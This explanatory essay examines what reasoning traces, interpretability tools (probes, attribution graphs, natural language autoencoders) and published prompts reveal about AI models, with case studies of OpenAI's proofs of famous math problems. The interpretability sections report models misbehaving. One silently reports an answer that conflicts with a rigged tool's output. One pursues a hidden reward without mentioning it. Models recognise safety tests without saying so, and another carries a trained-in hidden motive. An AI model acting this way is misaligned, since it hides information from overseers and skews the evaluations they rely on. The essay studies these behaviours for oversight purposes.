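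The graphs also don't show how attention selects which earlier tokens the model uses. When Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for the letter attached to the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Most hint tests use multiple-choice questions, so attribution graphs are of limited use for many of the questions researchers have used to measure faithfulness.

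Human labels add another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the table entry for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, and corrected the label only because they could test the feature on every pair of numbers below 100. Researchers can't test a feature labelled "harmful request" on every possible input.

### Answers that probes can read early

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from its activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses a simple kind for yes-or-no questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) records the activation just before the model starts its trace, averages these separately for questions it went on to answer yes and no, and subtracts:

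direction = average before "yes" − average before "no"

If the activation for a new question points in that direction, the probe predicts yes.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a more complex probe to follow DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss through whole traces. At successive points, they compared the probe with two other methods. One interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. The other used a second model to check whether the trace so far had indicated an answer.

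On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the interrupted model were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could find an answer in the text. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the second model improved. A value near zero means that the answer became readable inside the model and in the text at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

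Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. So most of an MMLU trace wasn't needed to get the answer right, although it may still have served as a check.

Backtracking and sudden realisations in the traces appeared almost entirely in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same point as the written doubt. A line like "wait, that's wrong" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the problem, but it doesn't show that the model changed its answer at that line.

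*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that probes test whether information is present, regardless of whether the model uses it. The answer a probe reads might be one of several candidates, or one the model later rejects. Probes can also miss information that is present. In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, simple probes that looked at one token at a time did little better than guessing, although the more complex probe showed that the information was there.

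### Turning activations into text

Probes answer only the question that researchers trained them on. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a way to get an open-ended description instead. They train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original:

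share explained = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and rebuilding gives an error of 3, the share is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so someone reading only its response would assume the tool had returned 491. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question.

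The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This is a plausible reading of the descriptions, but another reader might have found the word "deception" more damning.

The researchers can test a description by editing it. In another experiment, the user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the second copy to convert the original and edited texts into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much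 more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't occur through Anthropic's public interface. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme in a couplet, worked only about half the time.

The descriptions also contain false statements, such as that a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the prompt, because they could check those against its text but had nothing similar for claims about what the model was computing.

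The descriptions read like thoughts, which could give readers too much confidence in them. This style comes partly from summaries that both copies learned from before the main training. The researchers had told another Claude model to write these summaries by describing what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

It isn't clear that more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain the difference. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions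 could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Performance improved on all their tests early in training, but long training could make it worse on some.

The method still helps investigators. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI auditor looked for a hidden motive trained into a version of Haiku. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded only 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions, but less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model.

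### Recognising a test without saying so

If a model behaves well because it has recognised a safety test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers usually look for written remarks such as "this may be a test", but a model can represent its situation as a test without saying so in writing.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to separate test prompts from ordinary use. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe at each model's best layer picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ordinary prompts were real conversations and the test prompts came from a single set, so the probes may partly have detected differences in style.

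Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same thing in Opus 4.6 by generating descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as showing recognition if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test:

| Material | Responses showing internal recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 26% |
| A safety test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
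| Internal Claude Code sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

On the destructive-action test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Internal recognition of being tested exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, with no written recognition on seven of those ten.

A response is flagged if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes false alarms more likely. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5% of responses would be flagged by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that false alarms aren't the main explanation for the measured recognition. The researchers also made the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic, and measured recognition fell or stayed the same in all of them, though some of the differences could be noise. They say the percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure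 how strongly the model represents its situation as a test.

In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed the model's suspicion less often than the model wrote about it. The 50 tokens described were a small sample of responses thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right beside a written suspicion didn't mention it.

Researchers could check such tools better if they knew when a model had recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built for this purpose. The model produces a meaningless marker whenever it recognises a test, and its designers suppress any words that would reveal this recognition.

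The Jacobian lens, a newer tool described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, provides some evidence that recognition changes behaviour. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In some safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it detected words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model hadn't written. Removing the representations of those words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise hadn't. The tool can detect only concepts that fit in a single token, and its developers call it approximate and incomplete.

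### Is the trace only a story?

A written trace can reflect what happens inside the model, even though it did not in the cosine case. On hard GPQA questions, R1's answer became readable in its text about as soon as in its activations. In the square-root problem, the graph matched the written steps. In the blackmail test, the trace contained suspicions that the descriptions missed.

The internal tools are also least practical for the longest traces. An attribution graph explains only one output token. The text descriptions can run to about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trace could produce about five million tokens of text, with an unknown number of false claims. For a long proof, the trace is still the best available account of how the model reached it, and internal tools are better for checking a few suspicious steps.

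An internal finding deserves more trust than a written one when researchers have changed the feature and the output has moved as they predicted. The backwards cosine meets that standard. A probe result or a text description without such a test still needs confirmation, and a reader can misinterpret the word "deception" in a description as easily as a sentence in a trace.

Access to a model's activations lets researchers test causes that the model never put into words. A researcher who has only the text, even a complete raw trace, can delete a sentence and see what changes, but can't do the same with a suspicion the model didn't write down. With access to the activations, the researcher can remove the representation of that suspicion and run the same test.

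For leading hosted models, only the developer and anyone it gives access to can do this. Outsiders can repeat the work on open-weight models, and Anthropic has released its training code and several finished description systems for that purpose.

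## What experts inferred from one published trace

In May 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settled a famous problem in geometry, along with an edited reasoning trace from the unreleased model that produced it. Nine mathematicians wrote a paper about the result, and some of them used the trace to draw conclusions about how the model works. They couldn't examine the model's activations, so their conclusions depended on a text that a person or another model had rewritten.

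### The unit distance problem

The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a finer grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that its model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. The same day, Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that the exponent can be 1.014.

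Erdős's grid depends on numbers that are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. Each further prime factor of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow to fit the longer distances.

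The model fixed the primes and changed the number system instead. Its points come from number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions, and it let the size of the field, d, grow. In suitable fields, each of t chosen primes splits into d pairs of factors. Taking one factor from every pair gives 2^(td) combinations. These fall into at most H^d classes, where H is a constant, and combinations in the same class produce directions in which points can be one unit apart. The largest class must contain at least the average number, so:

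number of directions ≥ (2^t / H)^d

If t were 5 and H were 20, that would be at least 1.6^d. The number of points also grows exponentially with d, so the number of neighbours per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points. According to the conjecture, this was impossible.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released the proof, the mathematicians' companion paper and a version of the trace. People had a hand in at least the first two.

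OpenAI is the only named author of the proof, which Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* lists under the title *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result, according to Computational Complexity's *OpenAI Produces a Counterexample to the Erdos Conjecture* (2026). *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, states in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A reader can therefore credit the model with the argument, but not with the wording or the list of references.

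Alon and colleagues also give a shorter and more general proof than the model's. It needs only one splitting prime, an idea Will Sawin had after reading the model's version. Their worked example gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is barely above 1 but enough to refute the conjecture.

The announcement called the third document, OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an "abridged version" of the model's chain of thought. The document's one-sentence abstract instead calls it a "rewritten summary". Readers therefore can't assume that its sentences are the model's own, as they could if the text had only been shortened by cutting. The text is in the first person and contains lines such as "This seems too easy. Where is the catch?" The model may have written those words, or the rewriter may have chosen them to convey a longer passage of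 doubt.

OpenAI didn't say in either place who or what did the rewriting, or how much was removed. The document has about 125 pages, and Scientific American reported that the model produced "hundreds of pages". The rewriting would have removed more than half of a 300-page original, or about 86% of a 900-page one.

The mathematicians apparently had no better evidence than the public has now. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes how OpenAI gave them early access to the result, but Scientific American reported that outside experts had seen only an edited trace, not the original output. A passage the mathematicians quote also matches the released document word for word.

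A second round of cutting changed the impression that passage makes. Alon and colleagues quote it as a sign that the model saw a deep link between geometry and number theory. In their version, the model notes that the points in any best arrangement can have algebraic coordinates, though perhaps of enormous degree, and then suggests that this degree may be "a source of possible counterexamples". Their ellipsis omits the end of a sentence, where the model doesn't see how to get a useful bound from the algebraic coordinates. The omitted words show that the model was trying to prove Erdős right, got stuck, and then considered whether the obstacle could help to prove him wrong. Both versions contain the link to number theory, but the full one better shows how the model came to it.

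### The share of thoughts spent on counterexamples

Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought it notable that a large majority of the model's thoughts went into trying to construct a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. He took this as evidence of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try approaches that were unlikely to work, and a tendency to attempt constructions.

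This works only if the rewriting kept the proportions of the raw trace. Suppose the raw trace had 300 pages, half spent trying to prove the conjecture and half looking for counterexamples. If a rewriter condensed the failed proofs to 30 pages and the counterexamples to 95, 76% of the resulting 125 pages would be about counterexamples. Someone preparing a trace to accompany a disproof would have good reason to cut the failed proofs more heavily, since they contribute little to the result.

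Exact proportions wouldn't reveal the model's inclinations either, because once it had a promising construction, it had to work out the details, and all of that work counts as constructing a counterexample. Looking only at the part before the breakthrough would be fairer. In the opening pages of OpenAI's document, the model alternates between trying to prove the conjecture, using incidence geometry, Fourier analysis and the theory of rigid frameworks, and trying to disprove it, using roots of unity, shifted grids and number fields.

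The prompt could also have affected the balance. The team asked the model whether Erdős was right, according to Scientific American, but a small change in wording might have encouraged it to look for a counterexample. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its prompts, methods, training data or computing resources.

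The proof alone shows that the model tried an approach most experts thought hopeless, which supports Shankar's more modest claim that it was willing to do so. But one trace can't reveal a predisposition, which is a habit across many problems. Researchers would need traces from a range of problems, including some where the popular conjecture turned out to be true.

### When the key idea appeared

Shankar also wrote that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, in a paragraph that starts "Suppose optimistically that", and then moved towards the proof quite methodically.

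That speed may come from the rewriting. The dismissal of Fourier methods on page 5 takes only a few sentences, but the model may have written several pages about them that the rewriter condensed.

The path to the proof also looks less direct in the released text than in Shankar's description. The central idea, a fixed prime that splits in larger and larger fields, already appears on page 8. The model calculates that this would give a huge number of directions, writes "That cannot be right", and looks for a hidden drawback in the size of the numbers involved. On page 28 it returns to the idea, calling it "a dangerous thought", but drops it again after estimating that the construction would need too many points.

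By page 53, the text has a way around this problem, which is to divide a number by its complex conjugate. In a suitable field, the ratio has absolute value 1 under every way of mapping the field into the complex numbers, however large the original number is.

The next few pages deal with another obstacle. The construction needs 2^t to be larger than H, but H grows too fast if the model chooses the t primes first and then builds a field in which they split. On page 56 the model reverses the order, building the field first and then finding primes that split in it. These primes may be gigantic, but that only makes δ smaller, and any δ above zero refutes the conjecture. If the model uses ℓ primes to build the first field, t can grow in proportion to ℓ², while log H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so 2^t exceeds H for large enough ℓ.

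Sawin's contribution to the companion paper helps explain why the idea was so easy to drop. Someone generalising Erdős's grid would naturally pick one number field and use more and more primes. The main term is then the same for every field, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would do better. The released trace contains the same discouraging calculation on page 28, just before the "dangerous thought". The model had met the obstacle that an expert independently considers the natural one, which is some evidence that the passage records a real step in the search.

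Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He found increasing degree "very scary" because the calculations are hard to keep track of and often fail. He suggested that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such difficult calculations for longer without getting overwhelmed. The trace supports his suggestion for this problem, since the model gave up on the approach at least twice and came back to it. It is unclear how many more times this happened in the raw trace.

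The returns are also hard to interpret. The text starts over several times, and by page 23 it has introduced the same special type of field three times, the third time almost as if it were new. The model may have lost track of its earlier work, or the rewriter may have processed a very long trace in separate pieces, which could make a continuous search look like repeated restarts.

### Whether the model searches efficiently

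Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also studies automatic theorem proving, wanted to know whether AI looks for proofs much less efficiently than people do. His group has an informal measure of how hard a proof is to find, based on the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs with the hints. (This t is unrelated to the number of primes.) Without the hints, the expert would have to try all 2^k possibilities, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and about a billion for 30.

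Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs only short hints, such as to look for a counterexample or to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested another, to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. An AI that searched inefficiently could still find a proof like this, but would struggle with one that needed many surprising hints. Gowers saw no obvious signs of inefficiency in the trace, though he acknowledged that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each written step.

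He cautions that some reasoning may go unwritten, so even the raw trace would not include it. The rewriting is a more immediate problem because it may have removed the repetition and dead ends that would reveal an inefficient search.

The published trace still contains some repetition. In the first 36 pages, the model considers at least five times whether placing several copies of a known arrangement side by side would help, and each time it concludes that it wouldn't. A human mathematician would probably have remembered the answer. Each check takes only a few lines, so little of the published version is wasted, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often this happened in the original. The raw trace would show how much text this one search took, but not how many other attempts failed. OpenAI's chart of success rates provides some evidence about those failures.

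### Why the model used towers of degree three

The proof uses a tower of number fields, in which each field contains the one before. In a 2-tower the degree grows by factors of two, and in a 3-tower by factors of three. The model's proof uses 3-towers, while Alon and colleagues use 2-towers, which they find a little simpler to write down. In a footnote, they say the model's reason for using 3-towers is unclear and mention one line in the trace about possible "nuisances" with 2-towers.

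The released document gives a fuller explanation. By page 119, the model has gone through the whole argument with 2-towers, and it then tries 3-towers. The construction starts from fields that contain only real numbers under every mapping into the complex numbers. A step in a 2-tower can break this property because complex conjugation undoes itself when applied twice, so the proof needs extra conditions to prevent it. A step in a 3-tower can't break the property because three is odd. Over the next two pages, the model writes that this makes the extra conditions unnecessary, and it reworks the construction in detail.

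This reading of the trace has the best support, because the reason is mathematically sound and comes before the change, and the model then acts on it. The reason is enough to explain why the proof contains 3-towers, though it might not be the whole cause, since the model could also have seen more papers that use odd primes.

The mathematicians gave these pages little weight in their footnote, possibly because they had a shorter version, or because they read 125 dense pages quickly and remembered one line. Their preference for 2-towers could also have made the model's reasons seem less convincing. Readers may miss the passage that answers their question even when more of a trace is published.

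### Which papers the model drew on

Victor Wang asked whether Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had imagined that an AI might one day use their papers to get headline results, "as the CoT likely indicates". He cited two papers on towers of number fields, one by Hajir and Maire from 2001 and one by all three from 2021.

On page 55, the trace mentions "Hajir–Maire-type constructions" and correctly describes them as making chosen primes split throughout a tower. If the names were in the raw trace, the model associated them with the right technique. But the line doesn't identify a paper, and a rewriter who knew the subject well could have added the names.

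There is also some evidence that the model hadn't recalled the main result of the 2021 paper. That paper shows how to build a tower in which infinitely many primes split, which allows t to be arbitrarily large and removes the need to balance ℓ² against ℓ log ℓ. Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" for this reason, and say it uses a weaker version of the 2021 method. The model may have recalled only part of the paper, learned the technique from other work, or put it together from the 1964 theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, which the trace also names.

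A raw trace could narrow down where the model got the idea if it contained a title or a more specific recollection. If the model could search the web, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention, a log of its searches would be better evidence. But a model has no record of where it learned something in training, so it can correctly cite a paper for an idea it picked up from a lecture, a textbook and 20 later papers.

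### Credit for earlier ideas

Melanie Matchett Wood was concerned that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work. When human authors leave out such work, she wrote, other mathematicians assume they didn't know about it, because professional norms require authors to cite whatever influenced them. Mathematicians can't safely assume the same of a model that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with the whole literature. She told Scientific American that a human who knew the earlier results and left them out would be guilty of "professional malpractice".

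The step that sorts combinations of prime factors into classes is a good example. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used a similar step in a well-known 2007 paper. They needed two combinations in the same class, whose ratio gave them one number with useful properties, while the model needed a very large number in one class. The model uses this step in its final argument, in the closing pages of the trace, without naming anyone. A reader can't tell whether it took the idea from the 2007 paper, took it from somewhere else, or worked it out again. The underlying principle, that some class must contain at least the average number, is familiar to mathematics students.

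Mathematicians cite earlier work because it influenced them or because it came first. A literature search can show which work came first, but nobody can establish influence from this trace. The companion paper's abstract acknowledges the earlier work by attributing the crucial ideas "at least in retrospect" to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Golod and Shafarevich, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations that a group of mathematicians published on 2 June, similarly urges researchers to cite existing scholarship that an AI may have drawn on.

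This standard is workable because it doesn't depend on knowing what happened in training. It also makes the people who publish a result responsible for its references. OpenAI's staff revised the exposition of this proof before releasing it and could have added the missing citations then.

### What would settle each inference

| Evidence needed | Inferences |
|---|---|
| The released text | The model connected the problem with number fields, dropped the central idea and returned to it, and had a sound reason for using 3-towers |
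| The raw trace | How much of the writing concerned counterexamples, how quickly the model moved between ideas, how often it repeated itself, and whether the names and striking phrases are its own |
| Evidence beyond any trace of this run | Whether the model generally favours constructions, how much thought lay behind each written step, and which papers taught it the technique |

The inferences in the first row still depend on the rewriter not having invented whole episodes. That seems safe to assume for the mathematics, because the passages are detailed, fit together and lead to the published proof.

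OpenAI could settle much of the second row without releasing the raw trace. It could disclose the trace's original length, who or what rewrote it, and the instructions the rewriter followed. It could also let one or two of the nine mathematicians compare the versions in confidence and report whether the proportions had changed.

The questions in the last row would take different kinds of work to answer. Traces from many problems would test for a general preference, and tests of how much the model can solve without writing would give a rough idea of how much reasoning the trace leaves out. The question about papers is the hardest, because finding a paper in the training data would show that the model could have learned from it, but not that it did. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the paper and see whether it still finds the proof, but that would be too expensive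 to justify for a citation.

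## What a published prompt shows

People usually write or choose the prompt, so an exact copy shows what they told the model before it started work. With a reasoning trace, which the model writes, readers have to ask whether the text matches what the network computed. Anyone with access to the same model and scaffold can also rerun a prompt, or change a line to see what difference that makes, but the prompt doesn't explain why the model responded as it did.

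### The cycle double cover conjecture

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and published the prompt along with the proof. The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, and cycles, which are loops of edges. For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the outlines of the cube's six faces are cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles like this. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two.

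The proof is correct. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* reports that several groups, including OpenAI, have independently written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) and *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) rewrite it to make it easier to follow. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 1987 letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte as evidence that the problem had been open for at least 80 years, rather than the 50 given in press reports.

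OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and says that OpenAI prepared the write-up with Codex. The proof only has to deal with graphs in which three edges meet at every point, since mathematicians already knew that these were enough. It starts from a theorem of the 1970s, which gives each edge a label of three binary digits, never 000, so that the three labels at every point add up to 000 (without carrying). The proof then replaces each label with a pair of labels that add up to it:

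| Edge at one point | Original label | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| First | 001 | 000 and 001 |
| Second | 010 | 001 and 011 |
| Third | 011 | 000 and 011 |

Each new label at this point appears there exactly twice. If that is true at every point, each set of edges that share a label forms cycles, and every edge belongs to exactly two of these sets because its pair has two labels. The hard part is giving both ends of every edge the same pair. The proof uses linear algebra to show that this is always possible.

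### Whether the prompt contains a hint

OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* defines the problem and tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists. It allows up to 64 agents to work in parallel, but most of them must not know which approach currently looks best. Other agents must look for flaws in every candidate proof. The model must not answer that the problem is open or return partial results, and it must spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up.

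The prompt contains no instruction to turn a label into a pair of labels, and it does not name the theorem the proof starts from. If the published text is complete, no human supplied the key idea in the prompt. The prompt does contain two weaker kinds of help.

The prompt includes a list of 11 things for agents to explore, including "algebraic viewpoints" and "flow formulations". The labels in the proof are a flow, in the technical sense, so the list includes the right area. But it also includes embeddings, structural inductions and several others, and a graph theorist would think of flows anyway because researchers had used them on this problem for decades.

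A prompt that assumes a proof exists also gives the model a hint, since the model doesn't have to look for a counterexample. The size of the hint depends on how likely people already thought the conjecture was to be true. If mathematicians gave it a 90% chance of being true, being told that it is true provides log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits of information. If they gave a conjecture only a 5% chance of being false, being told that it is false provides about 4.3 bits.

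The prompt also includes warnings about particular mistakes, such as using reductions that create new bridges, relying on an equivalent version of the conjecture, and treating a route as close to completion when it ends in a lemma as strong as the conjecture. Someone who had watched earlier runs fail in these ways might write such warnings, but so might a graph theorist who had never used the model, or another model that OpenAI had asked to draft the prompt.

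### What the prompt leaves out

The document's abstract calls the published text the full prompt that led to the proof. That description doesn't show whether OpenAI had tried other prompts first, or how many times it ran this one. The prompt's wording suggests that it came from a template. The problem appears under the heading "Current task statement", and the model is told not to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". That phrase would be odd in a prompt written only for one famous conjecture.

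Most of the instructions the agents received are also missing. The prompt tells a root agent to launch rounds of work and redirect the others, so the root agent presumably wrote its own messages to them, which could have included the decisive suggestion. The document does not explain "multiagent v2", the feature it tells the model to use, or include the system prompt, if there was one.

Even a complete set of instructions wouldn't show what the model did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model finished in just under an hour, despite being told to spend at least eight. Perhaps it stopped because it had finished a proof. Some of the instructions also conflict. One passage tells the model to report its strongest partial result if no proof survives, but a later one forbids it to return any partial result. Since the model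 found a proof, nobody can tell which instruction it would have followed.

The prompt let the model search the web for background and standard theorems, but not for a solution to the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician quoted by The Decoder, traces the main ideas of OpenAI's proof to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which the proof doesn't cite. He assumes that such work influenced the model, because these systems usually begin by searching for every related paper. The prompt would have permitted at least some of that reading, but it doesn't show whether the model opened the 1983 paper, as a log of the searches would.

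Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* says that all it took was telling the AI not to give up. In the same article, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says more cautiously that most of the prompt is there to get the model to put in the effort. His description fits the text, and many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid open problems. But one successful run can't show that the encouragement was necessary. The model might have found the proof from the bare statement of the problem, or it might have needed the 64 agents but not the encouragement.

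### Attempts to use it again

Nobody appears to have published a controlled rerun of the prompt. *Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences* (2026) comes closest, using the prompt as a template for different problems, with five or six agents instead of 64. The paper reports that the AI's output was almost always correct but poorly organised, and that in a few cases its authors had to finish an argument themselves. They also think that explicitly asking for several agents is becoming obsolete as models grow more autonomous.

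This is some evidence that the template is useful outside OpenAI and without its resources, but not that it works better than a plain request. The authors used at least seven models for research, brainstorming and proofs, and don't report comparing the template with another prompt.

A rerun on the original conjecture is now harder to interpret because the proof is public. A newer model may have seen it in training, and any model with web access may find it. Researchers would need the same scaffold and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra from before the announcement, with web search switched off or restricted to older pages.

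Calling a product "the same model" can obscure some of its components. Scientific American, in a later article on AI and research mathematics, describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in an opaque framework. Companies use some models to check the main model's work and push it to try harder. A short prompt to such a product may therefore produce some of the persistence that OpenAI requested in its long prompt.

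### Reconstructed prompts in First Proof

First Proof is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians put together to test AI systems. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at all ten problems in the first round. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI says that at least five were probably correct and withdraws its earlier judgement that a sixth was.

OpenAI describes the human supervision as limited. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. Staff also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT about verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts.

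OpenAI later added an appendix of sample prompts, which it says "aim to simulate" the exchanges its staff had with the models. A simulated exchange can illustrate the kind of help people gave, but it is weaker evidence than a log, which would contain every prompt in order and word for word, including those that led nowhere. Suppose a staff member wrote "try the compactness argument again, but apply it to the boundary first." The first half returns the model to its own idea, but the second half may be the step that makes the proof work. Someone reconstructing the exchange afterwards could honestly summarise both as "retry the earlier strategy". People also remember successful prompts better than failed ones.

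A reader can't make up for this by running the examples, because the model was still in training and staff used successive versions of it. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, says the model solved two problems at first and at least three more as training went on. If a later attempt succeeded, the cause could have been a better suggestion, a better model or luck. OpenAI acknowledges that the process was a sprint and less clean than a proper evaluation.

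The cycle double cover release is much better in this respect because it gives the exact prompt for one named model. The First Proof account gives more detail about what people did between attempts, which the cycle double cover prompt does not describe.

### How much a small hint is worth

People can test a hint by giving it to a model that lacks it. Soon after OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint, according to Understanding AI. So the public model already had enough mathematical knowledge and skill to complete a disproof once it had the hint.

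Understanding AI doesn't say what the hint was, and "small" could mean very different things. A hint to look for a counterexample would leave nearly all the mathematics to the model. A hint to use number fields of increasing degree is only a few words longer but would reveal most of the central idea. In the paper by Alon and colleagues, Gowers suggests measuring a hint by the length of its code in an imaginary book of hints, where common advice gets the shortest codes. Advice to look for a counterexample would have a short code. But Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem, never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, so the hint would have been valuable to him.

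After the unit distance result, four mathematicians disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture was that, for any set of numbers, at least one of two collections must be nearly as large as possible: all the sums of two members, or all the products of two members. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) gave the problem to a version of GPT-5.5 Pro that OpenAI had released before the human proof appeared, with web search and other tools switched off. Huang also published the prompts.

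Huang's short prompts contain the theorem, followed by a request for a plan, a complete proof and a critical review. The model produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials, and in the other it identified the gap it couldn't close. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to over 99%.

Because the prompts are public, readers can see which hints Huang gave. The first prompt says that the conjecture is false, and the system prompt adds that mathematicians have accepted a proof. Huang points out that for an open problem, one could remove the first hint by asking for a proof in some runs and a disproof in others, which would take about twice as much computation. In Gowers's formula for the difficulty of a proof, that doubling corresponds to one missing bit. A machine that always tries both directions only doubles its work, while a person who never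 thinks of the second direction may spend a career on the wrong one.

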